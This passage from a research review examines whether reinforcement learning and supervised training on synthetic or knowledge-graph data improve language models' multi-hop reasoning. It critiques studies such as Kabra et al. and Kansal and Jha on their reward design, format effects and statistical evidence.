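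The results on combinations are weak partly because *OMEGA* defines combination strictly. It excludes problems that a model can solve by applying the two skills in sequence, which is what multi-hop questions require. In one example, the training problems ask for the common factors of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, and the test asks for the greatest common factor of two polynomials. The model has to see that an idea from one area applies in the other. The weak results are therefore compatible with the large gains that Yuan and colleagues reported on chained functions.

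*RL Grokking Recipe* uses the same three categories for programs that simulate moving objects. After RL, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined familiar elements in new ways, but almost none that involved a new kind of motion. The result for combinations is much better than *OMEGA*'s, probably because a program can often handle two familiar elements in separate pieces of code. Both studies found little or no transfer to problems that need a new idea. However, they tested small models after RL on narrow sets of problems, so they do not show that RL on a large and varied set would also fail.

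Some combinations are also harder to learn than others of the same size. Park, Kaur and Arora followed this during RL on Countdown. They represented each solution as a tree in which every operation joins two smaller results. Here are three ways of making 24 from four numbers:

| Shape of the tree | Example |
|---|---|
| Balanced | (8 − 2) × (5 − 1) |
| Deep, leaning left | ((8 − 2) × 5) − 6 |
| Deep, leaning right | 30 − (2 × (8 − 5)) |

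The models learned to solve larger problems than those in training and to produce tree shapes they had not seen, so they were reusing parts of solutions. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Right-leaning trees remained harder than left-leaning trees of the same depth. One possible reason is that in the last example the model must write "30 −" before it has worked out what to subtract, while in the second it can calculate as it goes. Most multi-hop questions resemble the second example once the model writes out its steps, because each hop starts from the result of the one before.

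## From artificial training data to real multi-hop questions

Most of the experiments so far trained models on invented facts, puzzles or competition problems and tested them on the same kinds of data. Generated data suits RL well because a program can produce any number of questions along with their answers. But it is useful in practice only if the improvement carries over to questions about real subjects.

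### Invented families and Wikipedia questions

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 training questions with each of four programs. PhantomWiki generated fictional populations of 25 people each and questions about them that took one to nine hops to answer. GSM-infinity generated school arithmetic problems with 2 to 20 operations. The third program generated questions about how members of a family are related, and the fourth generated puzzles about which speakers are lying.

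One PhantomWiki question asks for the hobby of Lannie Smock's daughter-in-law. The model has to find that Lannie's children are Eli and Gene, that only Gene has a wife, Dominique, and that her hobby is dominoes. A HotpotQA question asks which other towns merged into the ward that gave a Japanese electronics chain its name. Both questions require a bridge entity, but the wording of the HotpotQA question is much less predictable.

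Kabra and colleagues trained four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. Each training prompt contained all the facts the model needed, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They tested the models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, again with the relevant paragraphs in the prompt, mixed with distractors. They report gains on all five benchmarks from all four kinds of training data. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B's F1 scores were 56% to 131% higher. But this model started at only 36 F1 on HotpotQA and 14 on MuSiQue, so even if its score doubled, it could still get most questions wrong.

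The gains probably don't come from remembered benchmark answers, although contamination is a problem for HotpotQA. Scores also rose on CofCA, one of the five benchmarks, whose questions are rewritten so that memorised Wikipedia facts don't help.

What the models learned is less clear. Kabra and colleagues call it knowledge composition, but training on arithmetic and puzzles about liars also helped, and neither requires following relations from one article to another. As with Yuan and colleagues' string functions, RL may have taught something broader, such as working carefully through the supplied information.

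Qwen3-0.6B's written reasoning improved along with its answers. MuSiQue and CofCA list the correct answer to every hop, and more of these intermediate answers appeared in the model's reasoning as training went on, although the reward did not depend on them. This is plausible when the final answer is hard to guess, because a model that gets an intermediate answer wrong will rarely reach the right final one. However, the measure only records whether a name appears, so a model that mentioned more names from the paragraphs would also score higher.

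Results were mixed for two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This could be because they started with higher scores, or because limited memory forced Kabra and colleagues to use eight and four rollouts per question instead of 16. RL on real questions worked better than RL on the same number of generated ones, especially when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

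### Answer format and worked solutions

A model can score higher just by learning to put its answer in the required tags. To measure this effect, Kabra and colleagues ran RL with a reward only for using those tags. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went from 2 to 43 F1 on HotpotQA, so much of its apparent improvement in reasoning probably came from learning the format. The other three models gained little overall, and they conclude that all of the transfer in those three models came from composition.

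That conclusion is too strong for Qwen3-1.7B. Format training alone took it from 59 to 64 F1 on HotpotQA, and RL on GSM-infinity took it to 67. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so format could account for most of the gain from RL or for none of it. RL's advantage over format training is clearer for Qwen3-0.6B, which reached 38 with format training and 48 with RL.

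Kabra and colleagues also compared RL with SFT on GSM-infinity, which supplies worked solutions.

| Model | Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-infinity (accuracy) | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA (F1) | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-infinity (accuracy) | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA (F1) | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

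After SFT, the smaller model scored 4 points higher on real questions, which could be chance, and the larger one scored 2 points lower. The paper describes this as no improvement. RL clearly transferred better for both models, even though the smaller one had learned more arithmetic from SFT than from RL.

The style of the solutions may explain much of the difference. A typical one begins "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2", which is a poor example of how to reason about Wikipedia paragraphs. Ren and colleagues similarly found that training on short human maths solutions harmed a model's performance in other subjects, while training on long exploratory ones improved it. Kabra and colleagues did not try SFT on long solutions or on the RL model's own answers, so their result is stronger evidence against these particular solutions than against SFT.

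### Supervised training on symbols

SFT on artificial problems sometimes transfers. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on solutions that two larger models had written for three kinds of symbolic problem. For deduction, the model finds truth values that satisfy a logical formula. For induction, it continues a number sequence. For example, the sequence 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110 continues with 106, because it repeatedly doubles, subtracts 4, doubles and adds 3. For abduction, the model works backwards from a goal to truth values that would make it true.

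The tests were in ordinary language and included detective stories, claims to verify, and FOLIO, a set of logic questions that often require chaining several premises. None was a standard multi-hop benchmark, though FOLIO comes close. Scores on FOLIO rose for 30 of 32 versions of Llama and 11 of 32 versions of Qwen. Qwen's best version went from 78.3% to 84.2%.

The overall results are much less consistent. The 14.6-point gain that Cao and colleagues highlight comes from one version of Llama on one test, WinoWhy, in which the model judges whether an explanation is plausible. The next table counts how often the average over all five tests rose. Each cell covers eight versions, one for each combination of two teachers and four choices of training data (each kind of problem alone, or all three together).

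| What the training changed | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All the original weights | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Added layers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Added expert blocks, with a router to choose between them | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The average rose in 30 of 64 versions, so this training was about as likely to harm a model as to help it. Qwen's best version averaged 71.0%, up from 68.4%. Its teacher averaged only 67.0% on the same tests, so Qwen did more than copy a better reasoner. The same data lowered Qwen's average when training changed all the original weights, so whether SFT transfers depends partly on how the training alters the model.

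Some of the gains on WinoWhy could also be improvements in answer format. Several versions scored between 20% and 26% on that test, far below what guessing between "plausible" and "implausible" would give, so they were probably not giving usable answers.

### Medical chains with four possible answers

Training data can also come from real subjects. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, like the invented graph of Ann and Ben, and a path through it can become a multi-hop question. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used a language model to turn each path from a large medical graph into a description of a patient with four possible answers. They trained Qwen3-14B on paths of one to three hops, using SFT on 19,660 questions and then GRPO on 5,000. They tested it on 3,675 questions of two to five hops. The prompts contained no facts from the graph, so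 the model had to recall them.

Multiple-choice questions are a difficult setting for RL that rewards only the answer. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time reaches the right option by reasoning in 59% of cases. If choosing the treatment most often associated with the patient's disease works 60% of the time, that shortcut earns slightly more reward and is easier to learn. Its accuracy also doesn't fall as the chain gets longer. Guessing adds noise, because two random guesses at a four-option question will include exactly one right answer 37.5% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. In PhantomWiki, where the answer is one or more names or details from 25 articles, shortcuts and guesses succeed much less often.

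Kansal and Jha therefore added a reward for following the path. Let *T*(*P*) be the set of words that name the entities on path *P*, and *T*(*r*) the set of words in the model's reasoning *r*. The reward depends on the share of path words that the reasoning contains:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T(r)\cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}, \qquad R_{\text{path}} = \min(1.2\cdot\text{coverage} + 0.3\cdot m,\; 1.5),$$

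where *m* is 1 if at least two path words appear and 0 otherwise. A penalty for repetition lowers this reward. The answer itself earns 0.1 if right and −1 if wrong.

This reward depends on which entities the model mentions, but not on whether it connects them correctly. It can also be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. A wrong answer that mentions every path word earns −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a right answer that mentions none earns 0.1. Fonseka and Jha (2026) removed this problem in *Repair Before Reinforce* by giving the path reward only when the answer is right.

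| Sampled solution | Kansal and Jha's reward | Fonseka and Jha's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all path words | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Right answer, no path words | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, all path words | 0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, no path words | −1 | −1 |

### Accuracy on longer medical paths

Kansal and Jha's RL model answered 83.6% of all test questions correctly, against 76.0% for a model trained by SFT on the full training set. The gain was 7.5 points at four hops and 11.1 points at five, lengths absent from both models' training data. At five hops, the RL model scored 89.3%, its highest score at any length, and beat the general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those two models had not been trained on questions from this generator, so the comparison mostly shows the value of specialised training.

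A model that followed every hop should do worse on longer chains, because errors compound. Higher accuracy at five hops suggests that path length is a poor measure of the reasoning a question requires. One published example supports this. Its path runs from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy to oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The question describes a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma who needs to regain muscle, and the right answer is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus. The model reached this answer without mentioning hydroxycarbamide, and the brain tumours did not help either. On the questions rated hardest, regardless of path length, its accuracy was only 56.8%, compared with 48.9% after SFT and 19.9% for the original model.

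The evidence that the path reward caused the improvement is also weaker than it appears, because Kansal and Jha compared rewards on the smaller Qwen3-8B.

| Reward in RL after SFT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No RL | 70.9% |
| Answer only (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 79.5% |
| Answer only (0.1 if right, −1 if wrong) | 79.5% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.0% |
| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.2% |

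Most of the gain came from RL with any one of these signals, and adding the path reward to the best answer-only version brought another 2.7 points. Kansal and Jha credit the heavier penalty for wrong answers with making the combination work. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only differences between rewards matter. A right answer beats a wrong one by 1 under the first scheme and by 1.1 under the second, so the two give almost the same training signal. Consistent with this, the two answer-only runs finished level. The 14-point gap between the two combined runs must therefore have another cause, possibly chance variation between training runs. If runs can vary that much, a 2.7-point lead in a single comparison is weak evidence for the path reward.

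Shuffling the options made little difference. When Kansal and Jha rearranged the wrong answers but kept the right answer at the same letter, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Fonseka and Jha moved all four options in their own test, and average accuracy changed by less than a point. These checks make it unlikely that the models favoured certain letters, but a model could still be choosing options by their content without following the path.

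### Repairing single facts before RL

In earlier experiments, RL worked better once a model had learned the atomic skills, and Fonseka and Jha applied this idea to individual facts. They built one graph of about 6,000 triples for diabetes and another for gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. They used SFT to train Qwen3-14B on a one-hop question about every triple, then tested it on a second question about each triple. The program that wrote the questions received only the triple in one version, and also received related triples from the same passage of a medical article in the other.

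The models answered 96% to 98% of the second questions correctly. A language model then sorted the failures into false triples, badly written questions and real gaps in knowledge. Fonseka and Jha generated several new questions for each gap, trained the model again, and repeated the cycle for nine or ten rounds. Final accuracy was 100%, but only after they removed the triples that the judges rejected and those the model still could not learn. In the gastroparesis version with related triples, 5,922 of 6,018 triples remained.

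RL training then used about 5,500 one- and two-hop questions, and the test had 8,000 questions at each higher hop count. The table shows the results for that version.

| Training | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| SFT | 96.6% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| SFT, then RL | 96.8% | 93.9% | 90.6% |
| SFT, then repair | 96.8% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| SFT, then repair, then RL | 98.7% | 96.2% | 93.4% |

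RL added an average of 0.3 points without repair and 2.4 points after it. Gains were also larger after repair in the main comparisons for both diseases and both kinds of question, at 1.3 to 3.3 points compared with 0.1 to 1.2 points without it. Repair alone barely changed accuracy on the longer questions in this table, so its benefit appeared only once RL began. As with Cheng and colleagues' biographies, accuracy before RL poorly predicted how much RL would add.

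Fonseka and Jha conclude that RL needs a reliable base of single facts. That may be right, but the repair also gave the models many more rounds of SFT on newly worded questions. A fair control would give the unrepaired model the same amount of extra training on facts it could already recall. Without that control, the benefit could be due to either the filled gaps or the extra training.

The test was also fairly easy, since the untrained model got 84% to 90% right. This may be partly because Fonseka and Jha kept a question only if two larger Qwen models judged its answer and explanation correct. That filter probably removed some questions that are hard for Qwen models.

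### Reading facts and recalling them

People wrote or rewrote the questions in Kabra and colleagues' benchmarks, but the prompts supply every fact. The medical models had to recall facts, but a language model wrote their test questions in the same way as their training questions. Therefore, none of these experiments shows that training on an invented world helps a model combine real facts from memory.

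The training may help less when models must recall the facts themselves. In the biography experiment, models coped with unseen relations far better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had to recall them. Learning to move from one supplied article to the next may do nothing for a model that cannot retrieve the second fact. Researchers could test this directly by giving Kabra and colleagues' trained models MuSiQue questions without the paragraphs, keeping only those where the model already answers each single hop correctly. The test would have to use real facts, because the altered facts in rewritten benchmarks such as CofCA are not in the model's memory. It would also have to exclude multi-hop questions whose answers the model had memorised.
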